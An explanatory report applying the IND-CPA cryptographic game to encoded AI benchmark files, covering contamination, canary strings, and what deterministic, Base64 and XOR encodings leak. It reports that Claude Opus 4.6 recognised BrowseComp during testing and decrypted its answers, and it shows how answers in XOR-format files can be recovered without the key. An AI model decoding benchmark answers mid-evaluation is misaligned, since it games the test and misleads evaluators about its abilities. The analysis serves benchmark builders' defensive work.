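# IND-CPA as a test of whether encoded AI evaluation data reveals which items were seen

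## Why evaluation sets are published in encoded form

An evaluation set, or benchmark, is a collection of questions and tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Many people who build these sets post them online in encoded form to keep the text out of the data developers use to train the next model. The encoding is often deterministic, meaning that the same text always produces the same string. Cryptographers have a standard test of how much an encryption scheme reveals, called indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, or IND-CPA. Roughly, a scheme passes if an observer who can have any text encrypted still can't tell which of two texts a given ciphertext hides. Every deterministic scheme fails this test. That is a textbook result, but its implications for evaluation data mostly have to be derived from the definitions.

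### Items and how they leak

An evaluation set is made up of items, each consisting of a question or task and its reference answer. In MATH, a widely used set of 5,000 competition mathematics problems, an item is a problem and its worked solution. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, an item consists of a bug report from an open-source Python project, the fix a human programmer wrote, and the tests a correct fix must pass.

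Language models learn from very large amounts of text, much of which automated programs called crawlers copy from the web. Contamination is the presence of evaluation items, or their answers, in that training data. In *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) count both exact and lightly altered copies as contamination (the alteration might be different punctuation, a synonym or an added opening sentence), though they acknowledge that researchers disagree about the altered ones.

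Test items can enter training data when a crawler copies a test file from a public page, or a page that quotes them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) lists academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues as places where answers leak. Other kinds of data can also leak in large quantities. In *We Built a Tool to Protect Your Dataset From Simple Scrapers*, TurnTrout, Turner and colleagues (2025) report that about 250,000 transcripts from one of Anthropic's own safety experiments entered its training data from the public web. An early version of the model trained on this data then hallucinated details from the experiment's fictional scenarios.

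A model that has already seen a test's questions can score well without the skill being tested. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare this to a student who has seen the exam paper. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With up to about ten copies, scores stayed near those of a model trained on none, but at around a hundred they jumped to the maximum. When the experimenters reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to the level of the uncontaminated model, which suggests that the models had memorised solutions rather than gained a general skill at mathematics. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies,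 but the largest had only 344 million parameters, so the number of copies that matters for a frontier model may be quite different.

Frontier models also show the effect, though less cleanly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, from three companies, about each task over fifteen turns. All three could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the task for some items. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identifier. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set. Encoding the test file would probably have helped little, because the items came from public code repositories that developers train on anyway.

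*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) says developers make good-faith efforts to remove near-verbatim copies of test items before training, but describes looser forms of overlap as extremely hard to detect. To make test items easier to remove, many benchmark builders add a canary string, a unique marker, to every file of the test set. Developers can then drop any document that contains the marker. If a trained model can complete the string from memory, its training data included a document that contained it.

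The custom of putting canary strings in evaluation sets began with BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark of 2022, and it is unclear how well it has worked. *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that the BIG-bench string has turned up in GPT-4, two Claude models of the time, and, more recently, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. This is limited evidence that the models were trained on test items, because the string also appears in blog posts about evaluation and a model could have picked it up there. According to a comment on the same page, Google instead filters for the text of benchmark questions, with or without a canary. A canary works only if the developer acts on it. Encoding the data depends less on the developer's cooperation, which is a good part of its appeal.

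### Encoding, encryption and hashing

In the broadest sense, an encoding is any rule that turns a text into another string. Encodings differ in how one recovers the original text. A toy evaluation item might ask for the English translation of *bonjour*, with the reference answer "hello".

Base64 is an encoding that rewrites the bytes of a file in an alphabet of 64 printable characters. It involves no secret, so `hello` becomes `aGVsbG8=` for everyone, and anyone who recognises the format can reverse it. Software does so routinely, for example to open e-mail attachments, which are commonly sent in Base64.

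A cipher needs a key. The oldest classroom example shifts every letter along the alphabet, and the key is the size of the shift. With key 3, `hello` becomes `khoor`; with key 5 it becomes `mjqqt`. One can break this by trying all 25 shifts. A modern cipher such as AES has so many possible keys that nobody can try them all, but the principle is the same, and whoever has the key reads everything. (Some benchmarks for web-browsing models use XOR, an operation that combines each byte of the text with a byte derived from a key.)

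A one-way hash has no decoding step. SHA-256, the usual choice, maps a text of any length to 64 hexadecimal digits. For `hello` they begin `2cf24dba`, and for `Hello` they begin `185f8db3`. To recover the text, one has to guess it, hash the guess and compare the digits. A test builder can publish a hashed answer key so that others can check answers without the correct ones being printed.

People informally call data encoded with Base64, SHA-256 or a cipher "encrypted", but only a cipher encrypts. Base64 and SHA-256 are deterministic. A cipher's designer can make it deterministic too, or have it draw fresh randomness each time, so that encrypting "hello" twice gives two different strings.

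### Encrypt the file, publish the key

The practice of encrypting test sets goes back to Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*. They advise encrypting the test data before uploading it and putting the decryption key beside it. A password-protected zip archive is enough. They also advise attaching a licence with a "no derivatives" clause, such as CC BY-ND 4.0, to stop others from passing on the decrypted text.

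When Jacovi and colleagues write of encrypting "with a public key", they mean a key that is made public. The phrase can mislead because in public-key cryptography, one key encrypts and a different, secret key decrypts.

Test sets are published in encoded form, with the key alongside, to keep out programs that copy text in bulk. The authors count any test data that a crawler can reach as contaminated. They assume that evaluators and developers are "sincere actors" who value clean test data and will not cheat, and they leave strategies against dishonest ones to other researchers. The cipher can therefore be simple and fast "so long as it sufficiently distorts the text".

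The paper warns against standard obfuscation or compression without a key, because some crawling systems automatically decompress or deobfuscate whatever they collect. The warning seems to apply to Base64, which a pipeline can undo without knowing anything about the file. To undo a keyed cipher, someone has to build a step that finds the key and applies it, and a developer acting in good faith has no reason to build one.

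The scheme has gaps, most of which the paper acknowledges. The licence is more an encouragement than an enforceable rule, because decryption may not legally count as making an adaptation. One person who carelessly re-uploads the plain text can defeat the protection. Encryption also doesn't help when an evaluator queries a company's model over the internet, because the question must arrive in plain text and the company may later train on it. In that case, the paper recommends sending no test data until the company offers to exclude it from training. It also advises against building items from material whose solution is already online, a weakness that later affected SWE-bench Verified.

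Chen and colleagues also object that encryption depends on strong key management and fails once the private key leaks. The objection does not apply to this scheme, because everyone has the key from the start.

 

It would matter for a builder who publishes the encrypted file and keeps the key back.

### What guidance recommends now

Benchmark guidance quickly adopted the idea. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scores benchmarks against 46 criteria. A benchmark earns full marks on one of these if it carries a canary string throughout, or if its test files are encrypted and the key is published. The criterion also repeats the warning about obfuscation without a key. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a checklist for medical benchmarks, gives its top score for concrete steps such as encrypted test sets, gated access, canaries or overlap checks against open training corpora. In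 its account of what went wrong with SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI asks for password protection on posted datasets and strict filtering on canary strings.

Government bodies lean towards publishing less. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises that keeping questions, answers or both private reduces the risk of contamination. In late 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) suggested that developers share solution files only on request, or use other protections that make automated scraping harder. NIST, the US standards agency, has announced a programme that tests models on blind data in a sequestered environment. The pilot that Isaac and colleagues describe goes furthest, running the test in a sealed computing environment that hides the questions from Google and the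 model's weights from the evaluator.

Jacovi and colleagues point out, though, that leaderboards with hidden answers take time and money to maintain and tend to lapse. Chen and colleagues add that hidden answers stop outsiders from verifying results or analysing errors. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends holding out part of the evaluation set and building in contamination tests, which leaves room for publishing the rest. I suspect encoded publication survives because it takes little time or money and still lets anyone run the evaluation.

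*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five routes by which an answer can reach a model. Keeping the evaluation set private closes only the direct route, in which the items enter the training data. A model can still have trained on the documents from which the items were written, on later reports of an outcome it is supposed to predict, or on so many problems of the same pattern that a new one no longer tests it. It can also find the answer during the evaluation. Encoding the published file helps against the direct route, and it helps against finding the answer during the evaluation only as long as the model does not decode the file.

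### Four observers and three kinds of leak

Whether an encoding works depends on who is looking. Jacovi and colleagues had the crawler in mind, but at least three other observers are worth distinguishing. This division is an analytical device based on what each observer holds, not a published taxonomy.

The crawler copies files without decoding them. All it holds is the encoded string, which it passes on into somebody's training data.

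An outside party who holds the encoded file has time and a reason to examine it. They might be a competitor curious about a hidden test, or an auditor who has received an encoded training set and wants to know whether it contains test items. If the key is public, they can decode the file. If the builder has kept the key secret, what they can learn depends on the encoding and on whether they have encoder access, meaning they can have texts of their choice encoded.

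Another outside party may never see the file but can query a trained model or inspect its weights. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified is an example.

The model itself can also encounter encoded items, either in training or during a test. In training, the encoded strings may be part of its data, and it may or may not learn anything from them. During a test, a model that can browse the web and run code can find the encoded file and decode it. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6, while taking BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information on the web, recognised the test and decrypted its answers. The 2023 threat model covers sincere developers and crawlers that leave files unopened, but not a model that can decode them.

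Each of these observers might learn an item's text, its answer, or only whether the item was in an encoded set or a model's training data. A membership test checks whether a given item is in a set, using the set's encoded form. Membership inference means inferring from a model's behaviour or weights whether the item was in its training data.

An evaluation set can leak its text, its answers or its membership (which items were seen), and one can leak without the others. A hashed answer key lets an observer confirm a guessed answer while the text of the question stays hidden. In the MATH experiment, training on a single copy of the test set left scores near the baseline, so the models had gained almost no usable answers, but the exposure was still measurable. Schaeffer and colleagues found that in almost all of their models, the single copy lowered the loss on the reference solutions (a measure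 of how improbable the text is under the model) below the level that, by their estimate, any amount of training without the test set could reach. The 2023 requirement that a cipher distort the text likewise concerns text and answers, so a cipher can fully meet it and still reveal membership.

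## The IND-CPA game and why every deterministic scheme loses it

A cipher can reveal its messages even if nobody can break it. Bellare and Rogaway's textbook chapter *Symmetric Encryption* gives the example of a missile command centre that sends only "fire" or "don't fire", encrypted with a strong deterministic cipher. An eavesdropper copies the first ciphertext but cannot decrypt it. When a missile then takes off, the eavesdropper learns that the ciphertext meant "fire", and can read every later message by checking whether its ciphertext matches the first.

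So a scheme can be insecure even if nobody can recover the key or a whole text from its ciphertext, because an observer might still learn part of the text. In another of Bellare and Rogaway's examples, a client sends a broker one bit per stock, with 1 meaning buy. If the sum of the bits leaks, the observer knows how many stocks the client is buying. There are too many such leaks to list, so IND-CPA covers them all with the single task of telling which of two texts a ciphertext encrypts.

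### The game step by step

In the game, a challenger holds the key, and an observer (cryptographers say "adversary") tries to learn something without it. With a secret-key cipher, they play as follows.

1. The challenger draws a key at random and keeps it secret.
2. The observer sends the challenger any texts they like and gets back the encodings under that key. This is encoder access. The observer can look at each answer before choosing the next text.
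3. The observer names two texts of equal length, text 0 and text 1.
4. The challenger tosses a fair coin, hides the result, encodes text 0 or text 1 accordingly, and hands over the output. This output is the challenge ciphertext.
5. The observer may keep asking for encodings, including encodings of text 0 and text 1.
6. The observer guesses which text the challenger encoded.

Step 5 looks far too generous, but a good scheme survives it.

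An observer who ignores the ciphertext and guesses at random is right half the time, so cryptographers measure success from that baseline:

advantage = 2 Pr[correct guess] - 1

Pr[correct guess] is the probability of a correct guess over many plays, each with a new key and a new coin toss. Random guessing gives an advantage of 0, being right 75% of the time gives 0.5, and always being right gives 1. Some definitions leave out the doubling. The blog post *Why IND-CPA implies randomized encryption* defines advantage as the distance of the winning probability from 1/2, so a perfect observer has an advantage of 0.5.

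A second formula for the advantage will be useful for whole test sets. Let p1 be the probability that the observer answers "text 1" when the challenger encoded text 1, and p0 the probability that the observer answers "text 1" when the challenger encoded text 0. The coin is fair, so the probability of a correct guess is half of p1 plus half of (1 - p0). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives the advantage as p1 - p0, which is how much the probability of answering "text 1" changes with the hidden text.

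A scheme passes if no observer with practical computing time and a practical number of queries gets an advantage noticeably above 0. Bellare and Rogaway calculate a bound on this advantage for AES in a randomised mode, used to encrypt about a billion messages of one kilobyte each. Assuming no attack on AES is better than a well-known generic one, the advantage is at most 1 in 2^55, or about 3 in 10^17.

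### Public keys, and where the definition comes from

The idea began with public-key cryptography, where everyone has the encryption key. In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) wanted, among other things, to let people play cards over the telephone, where a leak of one card's colour would spoil the game. In their scheme, the sender encrypts a message bit by bit, randomly picking one of many possible encodings for each 0 or 1. They also gave the first formal definitions of what such a scheme should achieve.

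In the public-key game, the observer receives the key at the start and can encrypt whatever they like, so steps 2 and 5 need no help from the challenger. They can't do this when the key is secret, so the rules have to give them access to the encoder. Bellare, Desai and colleagues worked out this secret-key version in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (1997), and the six steps above follow the definition they call "find-then-guess" in the paper's full version (2000).

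The key that benchmark builders post next to a test file is not a public key in this sense, since it also decrypts.

### The repeat query

The invented test questions "What is the capital of Peru?" and "What is the capital of Cuba?" are a legal pair because both are 28 characters long. In this example, the challenger uses an arbitrarily strong deterministic cipher with a secret key.

The observer submits the Peru question as text 0 and the Cuba question as text 1, and receives a challenge ciphertext, say a string that starts with `7c1e`. The observer then uses step 5 to request the encoding of the Peru question, and guesses Peru if the result is the same string or Cuba if it is a different one, say a string that starts with `b05a`.

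This observer always guesses correctly. If the challenger encoded the Peru question, a deterministic cipher must produce the same string when it encodes that question again. If the challenger encoded the Cuba question, the two strings must differ, because a string that stood for both questions could not be decrypted reliably, even with the key. The probability of a correct guess is therefore 1, and the advantage is 2 × 1 - 1 = 1, the highest possible. The observer needed only one query and one comparison, and learned nothing about the key.

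This is a standard result. Goldwasser and Micali note it, with RSA as their example of a deterministic scheme. Heninger (2026) proves it in one line in *CSE 107*, a cryptography course at the University of California, San Diego. Bellare and Rogaway prove it for a variant of the game in which the observer submits several pairs of texts and the challenger always encodes the same side, left or right. For example, the observer can submit (Peru, Cuba) and then (Cuba, Cuba). If the two ciphertexts match, the challenger is encoding the right-hand texts.

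A short derivation extends the attack to the other encodings that benchmark builders use. Base64 has no key, so the observer can run the encoder themselves, though decoding the string would be simpler. SHA-256 has no decoder, so decodability can't guarantee that the two questions produce different strings, but the chance that two given questions share a hash is negligible. The repeat query therefore works against deterministic keyless codes, ciphers and hashes.

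A randomised scheme defeats the repeat query because encoding the Peru question again produces a new string. That string won't match the challenge ciphertext whichever question the challenger encoded, so the observer is back to guessing.

What a deterministic scheme leaks is equality. Rosulek (2017), in *Security against Chosen Plaintext Attacks*, describes the attack as an equality test on encrypted data. A later version of his text, Engineering LibreTexts' *Limits of Deterministic Encryption*, compares encryption to sealed envelopes, and one shouldn't be able to tell whether two sealed envelopes contain the same letter. He recommends checking any proposed scheme for determinism before looking at anything else. (Cryptographers also have weaker definitions, which some deterministic schemes can meet.)

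Varying the output is necessary for IND-CPA security but not sufficient. Bellare and Rogaway describe a scheme that mixes a message counter into each text before encrypting it, so that the same text never gives the same ciphertext twice. The counter goes up by one each time, so the observer can predict it and choose a second text that differs from the first in a way that cancels the change in the counter. A block then repeats in the output, which again gives the observer an advantage of 1.

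### Why telling two texts apart covers every other leak

Semantic security, the other definition that Goldwasser and Micali introduced, connects picking out one of two texts to reading a test file. A scheme is semantically secure if anything an observer can feasibly work out about a text from its ciphertext, they could work out about as well without it.

Semantic security is measured against what an observer could guess without the encoded file. If 40% of the answers in a multiple-choice test are C, an observer who has never seen the file can say "C" for every item and be right 40% of the time. A semantically secure encoding ensures that having the encoded items doesn't noticeably raise that figure, but it can't lower it.

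A scheme that passes IND-CPA is semantically secure. Rosulek gives the argument for the last bit of a text, and it also applies to an answer letter. Suppose a program could take any encoded item whose answer was B or C and output the right letter 60% of the time. An observer in the game could then choose two texts, the same question with answer B and with answer C, and run the program on the challenge ciphertext. The observer would be right 60% of the time, an advantage of 0.2. If the scheme passes, no such observer exists, so the program can't exist either. The same argument works for the subject of a question, its language, or any other property that can differ between two texts of equal length.

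Conversely, Bellare and colleagues prove that a scheme with semantic security also has indistinguishability, so the two definitions are equivalent. Yao independently proposed a third definition, and Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, compared all three, which turned out to be essentially equivalent. This is decent evidence that the IND-CPA definition is not arbitrary.

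Deterministic schemes fail semantic security as well. Goldwasser and Micali argue that if every text has exactly one ciphertext, then whether that ciphertext is an even number is a fact about the text, and anyone who sees the ciphertext can learn it. A benchmark builder might reasonably not care about such a contrived leak, but deterministic encryption also leaks whether an entry matches a question the attacker already has, which is exactly what a membership test has to establish.

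### From one item to a whole set

The game needs a version for lists before it can apply to a whole evaluation set. The proof technique is published and standard, but applying it to item lists is this report's own derivation.

The observer names two lists, A and B, of n items each. Items in the same position have the same length, and the lists differ in d positions. The challenger draws a key, tosses a coin to choose a list, and encodes each item of that list separately under the key. If the scheme is randomised, each item gets fresh randomness. The observer can use the encoder throughout and must say which list the challenger encoded.

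If no observer has an advantage above e in the game with one challenge, then no observer has an advantage above d times e in the game with lists.

To see why, take two lists of 500 items that differ only in positions 10, 20 and 30, so that d is 3. Build a chain of lists that turns A into B one item at a time:

- H0 is list A.
- H1 is list A with item 10 taken from B.
- H2 is list A with items 10 and 20 taken from B.
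- H3 is list A with items 10, 20 and 30 taken from B, which makes it list B.

The two lists in the middle are hybrids, and cryptographers call this a hybrid argument. Take any observer who plays the list game, and write q0, q1, q2 and q3 for the probabilities that they answer "B" when they see an encoding of H0, H1, H2 and H3. Their advantage is q3 - q0, which one can split up:

q3 - q0 = (q1 - q0) + (q2 - q1) + (q3 - q2)

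Each bracket compares two lists that differ in a single item, so a player of the one-item game can use the list observer to play. For the middle bracket, the player names the two candidates for position 20 and receives a challenge ciphertext. They use encoder access to encode the other 499 items, taking item 10 from B and item 30 from A. They put the challenge ciphertext in position 20, show the assembled file to the list observer, and give the observer's answer as their own. The file encodes H1 if the challenge encodes A's item, and H2 if it encodes B's. The player's advantage is therefore q2 - q1, which by assumption can't exceed e. The same bound holds for the other two brackets, so the sum is at most 3e. With d differing items there are d brackets, and the bound is d times e.

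The player in this argument makes n - 1 extra queries and spends as much time as the list observer, so the bound e has to hold for observers with that many queries and that much time. The player also needs encoder access to fill in the other 499 positions.

Published versions of the proof differ mainly in what they count. A lecture in the Chinese University of Hong Kong's *CSCI 5440* (2011) proves the bound for any two sequences of c messages, with a factor of c. Counting only the positions where the sequences differ refines this bound slightly. Katz, Anand and colleagues (2004) use the technique in *CMSC 858K — Advanced Topics in Cryptography* to extend public-key security from one message to many. Goldwasser and Micali used a form of it in 1984, changing one message into another one bit at a time.

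For a membership test, the relevant case is d = 1. Let list A contain the Peru question in position 20 and list B the Cuba question, with everything else the same. Under a scheme that passes, nobody can tell the two encoded files apart with an advantage above e, even if they know the text of all the other items. In this sense, the scheme hides whether a given question is in the file. A deterministic scheme gives no such protection, because a single repeat query for the Peru question reveals whether it is there.

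Bellare and colleagues show that for some schemes the factor d reflects a real danger and is not only slack in the proof. They construct a scheme that encrypts properly except that it leaves each message in plain text with probability 1/q. A faulty tool for encoding evaluation data might similarly leave each item unencrypted with probability 1 in 500. An observer who gets a single challenge is helped only if that item is in plain text, so their advantage is about 0.002. If the observer instead has to tell apart two lists of 500 items that differ in every position, one exposed item is enough to identify the list. The chance of at least one exposed item is about 63%, so the advantage is about 0.63, compared with an upper bound of 500 × 0.002 = 1.

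For well-designed schemes, one can often avoid the factor by proving security for many challenges at once. The bound of 1 in 2^55 for AES already covers the billion messages together, so there is no need to multiply it by the number of items.

Deterministic schemes are even easier to break when the observer names lists instead of single items, because the observer no longer needs access to the encoder. One list can contain the Peru question twice, and the other can contain the Peru question and the Cuba question. If two strings in the encoded file match, the file encodes the first list. The Hong Kong lecture uses this repeated-message attack to rule out every deterministic scheme before it introduces chosen plaintexts.

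### What passing does not promise

The IND-CPA game doesn't test whether an encoding leaks the length or number of items. The two texts must have equal length, and the two lists must have the same number of items, because ordinary encryption hides neither property. An encoded file can therefore pass IND-CPA and still reveal that it has 500 entries and that entry 212 has an unusually long reference answer. If an observer knows that only one question in a candidate set has an answer that long, the length alone may identify the question. To hide lengths and counts, a builder has to take the separate steps of padding every item to the same length and adding dummy entries.

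The guarantee also doesn't cover an observer who holds the key. When the Hong Kong lecture introduces encoder access, it explains that one can't give the observer the key to encrypt with, because they could then decrypt everything. A builder who publishes the key beside the file, as Jacovi and colleagues advise, deliberately gives up the guarantee, and a randomised cipher wouldn't restore it.

Passing IND-CPA also doesn't prevent tampering. In counter mode, a common way to use a cipher such as AES, the sender combines the text with a stream of key-dependent bits using XOR. This mode passes IND-CPA when used correctly but, as Bellare and Rogaway point out, flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted text. In ASCII, the standard character code, the letters B and C differ only in their last bit. Someone who hosts a copy of an encrypted test and knows where an answer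 letter is could therefore change the reference answer from B to C without the key. Preventing this requires a separate integrity check, such as a digital signature.

Flipping bits can also break secrecy if the observer can get ciphertexts decrypted. Suppose a scoring service decrypts any file a user uploads and displays the contents, but refuses the original test file. The user flips every bit of an item encrypted in counter mode, has the service decrypt the altered version, and flips the bits of the result to recover the item. The user therefore has advantage 1. The stricter test for this situation is indistinguishability under chosen-ciphertext attack.

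Bellare and Rogaway point out in an exercise that a scheme can pass the IND-CPA test and still reveal whether two ciphertexts were made with the same key. Someone might then be able to tell that two encrypted benchmarks came from the same builder, without being able to read either.

### Whether chosen texts are realistic

A benchmark builder might object that this game has little to do with their situation. They encrypt a file once and post it. They don't encrypt texts for strangers, so they may not see why it matters that a scheme fails when they do.

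The objection does not apply to keyless encodings. Practically every programming language includes Base64 and SHA-256, and anyone who can run them has encoder access. The same is true of a deterministic cipher with a published key. In these cases anyone with a laptop can carry out a chosen-plaintext attack, so assuming that the observer can do so is not as generous as it sounds.

When the key is secret, an outsider needs the builder's cooperation to get chosen text encrypted, but the builder may cooperate without meaning to. Heninger mentions that the British military laid mines in particular places during the Second World War, hoping the Germans would send encrypted messages about those places. *CSE 599b*, a course at the University of Washington, describes how American codebreakers found the code "AF" in Japanese messages about a planned attack and suspected that it stood for Midway Island.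 They told the base there to report a shortage of fresh water, and soon intercepted a Japanese message that AF was low on water. The trick worked because the code for a place was always the same. Heninger's modern example is a web page whose scripts cause a visitor's browser to open encrypted connections.

A hypothetical example shows an equivalent for evaluation data. Suppose a test builder accepts questions from outside contributors, encrypts each one deterministically under a secret key, and publishes an updated file after every submission. A contributor can then identify the new string as the encoding of a text they chose. If the builder uses the same key for a second, hidden test, the contributor can look for that string there too. An online tool that encrypts submissions on request would give the same access faster.

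The objection does hold for a builder who encrypts one file under a secret key, includes no text from outsiders and never uses the key again. An outsider then can't make the repeat query, so the scheme's failure of IND-CPA doesn't by itself show that they can tell whether a particular question is in the file. They can still see which entries are equal.

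## What a deterministically encoded test file reveals

Suppose someone has a copy of an encoded test file and wants to know whether it contains the question "What is the capital of Peru?" They can encode the question themselves and search the file for the result. This is the repeat query from the IND-CPA game, with a whole file in place of the challenge ciphertext. It works under three conditions:

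1. The encoding is deterministic.
2. The observer can encode a question of their choice, under the file's key if there is one.
3. The observer has the encoded file.

The search finds a match exactly when the question is in the file, so this membership test has an advantage of 1, for the same reasons as the repeat query. This argument follows from the definitions and is not a published result about test files. The examples that follow use published file formats, but the calculations of what those formats leak are also derived.

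The candidate has to match the stored text exactly. An extra space or a different apostrophe changes the encoding, so a failed search shows only that this exact wording is missing. The candidate also has to match the unit that the builder encoded. If the builder joins each question to its answer before encoding, the observer needs both. If the builder encrypts the whole test as one archive, as Jacovi and colleagues suggest, the observer would need the entire test and could not check for single questions.

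### Encodings without a key

An observer can decode a Base64 file and read it, so they have little reason to search it for an encoded question. The search is more useful against a file of hashes.

Base64 also lets an observer recognise texts without decoding them. Each character stands for 6 bits, and a byte has 8, so 12 bytes (96 bits) fill exactly 16 characters. Two texts with the same first 12 bytes therefore have the same first 16 characters in Base64. The opening "What is the ", including the final space, is 12 bytes long and always becomes `V2hhdCBpcyB0aGUg`. A developer could search training data for that string to find encoded questions that begin this way. The search would find such a question in the middle of an encoded text only if the question starts a multiple of three bytes into it.

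### When the key comes with the file

MMBrowseComp, a test for models that browse the web using images as well as text, gives every record its own canary field. The canary is also the password. The builder encodes a text in this format as follows.

1. Compute the SHA-256 digest of the canary, which is 32 bytes long.
2. Repeat the digest until it is as long as the text.
3. Combine the text and the repeated digest byte by byte with XOR.
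4. Write the result in Base64.

The decryption program reads the canary from each record and reverses these steps. It uses the same canary for the question, the answer and the checklist entries.

BrowseComp, the OpenAI test whose answers Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted, has essentially the same format. According to Inspect Evals' *BrowseComp*, the documentation for a ready-to-run version of the test, each of its 1,266 entries holds a question, an answer and the canary used to encrypt and decrypt them. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*, a scathing blog post, describes OpenAI's code as using a SHA-256 digest, repetition, XOR and Base64. CAMEL-AI's *Camel.benchmarks.browsecomp*, the documentation for an agent toolkit, also describes the digest, XOR and Base64. The minor differences are that OpenAI distributes a CSV file instead of JSON records and that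 the descriptions of BrowseComp don't mention a checklist.

Anyone who downloads either file has the key, so IND-CPA, which assumes a secret key, has nothing to measure.

A better cipher doesn't change this if the passphrase is public. BrowseComp-V3's *BCV3 Decryption Guide* describes a related test that uses AES-256-GCM, a modern cipher, with 16 random bytes as a starting value. The same question encodes differently each time, so searching for an encoded copy of it fails. But the guide prints the passphrase, so an observer can decrypt every record and search the plain text. The cipher's integrity tag, which detects changes to the ciphertext, doesn't stop deliberate tampering either, because anyone with the passphrase can alter an answer and compute a new tag.

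The XOR format is meant to stop crawlers, not readers. A pipeline that automatically decodes Base64 gets only scrambled bytes, so the format avoids the weakness that Jacovi and colleagues warned about. It also needs only Python's standard library, whereas BrowseComp-V3's cipher needs an extra package.

flyingpenguin argues that "obfuscation" is the right word for a scheme that puts the key in the next column. That seems fair, but it isn't evidence that the scheme fails against crawlers. The objection has more force when builders promise more. Zhou, Leon and colleagues, in *BrowseComp-ZH*, a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp, write that they encrypt all samples to "prevent unauthorized pretraining". Their decryption program asks for a canary that is in the file itself. A developer who wanted to train on the questions could do so with very little effort, so the encryption prevents accidents,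 not deliberate misuse.

Storing the canary in each record also helps if the decrypted text leaks. The MMBrowseComp program leaves the canary in place when it writes out the decrypted text, so if a careless user posts that file, every record still has a marker that developers can filter on. MMSearch-Plus, a set of 311 tasks that combine images and web search, has no canary field in its records. Users type the canary in when they run the program, so a decrypted copy has no marker unless someone adds one.

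### When the builder keeps the key

If the builder keeps the key secret and uses a strong but deterministic cipher, the membership argument works only if an outsider can get the builder to encode the Peru question. The file still reveals which entries are identical and how often each one occurs.

Deterministic encoding can be enough to expose an answer key. Suppose the builder of a hypothetical test with 500 multiple-choice questions posts the questions in plain text and encrypts each answer letter separately. The answer column contains only four different strings, which occur, say, 200, 120, 100 and 80 times.

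An observer who works out that the answer to one question is C can look up the string beside it. If that string is the most common one, they now know 200 of the 500 answers. Assigning the other three letters to the other three strings at random will get another 100 right on average, for a total of 60%. Without the encrypted column, an observer who knew that C was the most common answer could do no better on the unsolved questions than answer C throughout, which gives about 40%. Once they have solved three questions with three different answers, they can read the entire key, because the remaining letter must belong to the remaining string.

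Frequencies alone may also reveal the answers. If C was the answer to 40% of the questions in last year's test, the string that makes up 40% of this year's encrypted answer column is probably C. A builder can avoid both problems by encrypting each answer together with its question, which removes the repeats, or by using a randomised cipher.

If the builder encrypts next year's test under the same key, anyone with both files can also see which entries the builder kept or replaced. The comparison doesn't reveal what the entries say, but someone who already knows an old question and its position in the old file can find out whether it is still in use.

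Some deterministic ciphers also reveal partial matches. Electronic codebook mode, the simplest way to use AES, encrypts each 16-byte block separately. The Peru and Cuba questions both start with the 16 bytes "What is the capi", so their first encrypted blocks are the same.

Encryption doesn't protect the parts of a record that the builder leaves in plain text. In MMSearch-Plus, the program *decrypt after load* decrypts the questions, the answers, and any video addresses and paper identifiers. The images and the labels for category and difficulty are not encrypted. Someone who knew one of the images could therefore find its task in the file by looking for that image, even if the builders had kept the canary secret.

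### The XOR format without its canary

A builder might delete the canaries from an XOR-format file before posting it and send them only to approved testers. This would be much weaker than a strong deterministic cipher under a secret key, because the XOR format repeats the same 32 bytes.

XOR gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ, so combining a text with the same key twice restores the text. In each record, the question Q and the answer A both start at the first byte of the same key K. If an observer combines the two encrypted texts, the key cancels:

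(Q XOR K) XOR (A XOR K) = Q XOR A

In an invented record, the question starts with "Whic" and the answer is "1987". The table gives the bytes in hexadecimal, with an arbitrary key.

| | Byte 1 | Byte 2 | Byte 3 | Byte 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, "Whic" | 57 | 68 | 69 | 63 |
| Answer, "1987" | 31 | 39 | 38 | 37 |
| Key | a7 | 1c | 90 | 3e |
| Encrypted question | f0 | 74 | f9 | 5d |
| Encrypted answer | 96 | 25 | a8 | 09 |
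| Both encrypted texts combined | 66 | 51 | 51 | 54 |

Any other key would give the same last row. An observer who knows the question combines 66 51 51 54 with the bytes of "Whic", gets 31 39 38 37, and reads "1987" without the key.

Someone who doesn't know the question can try common openings. "Who " would make the answer "19>t", "When" would make it "194:", and "What" would make it "190" followed by a space. A fourth opening, "Whic", is the only one of these that gives a plausible answer.

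An observer who knows the first 32 bytes of the question can combine them with the encrypted question to recover the whole key, then read everything else in the record, including a long answer or a checklist. They still don't have the canary, but they don't need it because the program uses only its digest.

The repeating key also allows a membership test that needs no access to the encoder. The observer XORs the candidate question with each encrypted question. If the two questions match, the text cancels and leaves only the key, which repeats every 32 bytes. Otherwise, the result will almost never repeat this way. The Peru question, at 28 bytes, is too short for this test, but BrowseComp questions are much longer. BrowseComp prompts average 811 characters, according to EvalScope, another evaluation toolkit. About 220 of these are fixed instructions, so the average question has about 590 characters,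 and the key repeats about 18 times.

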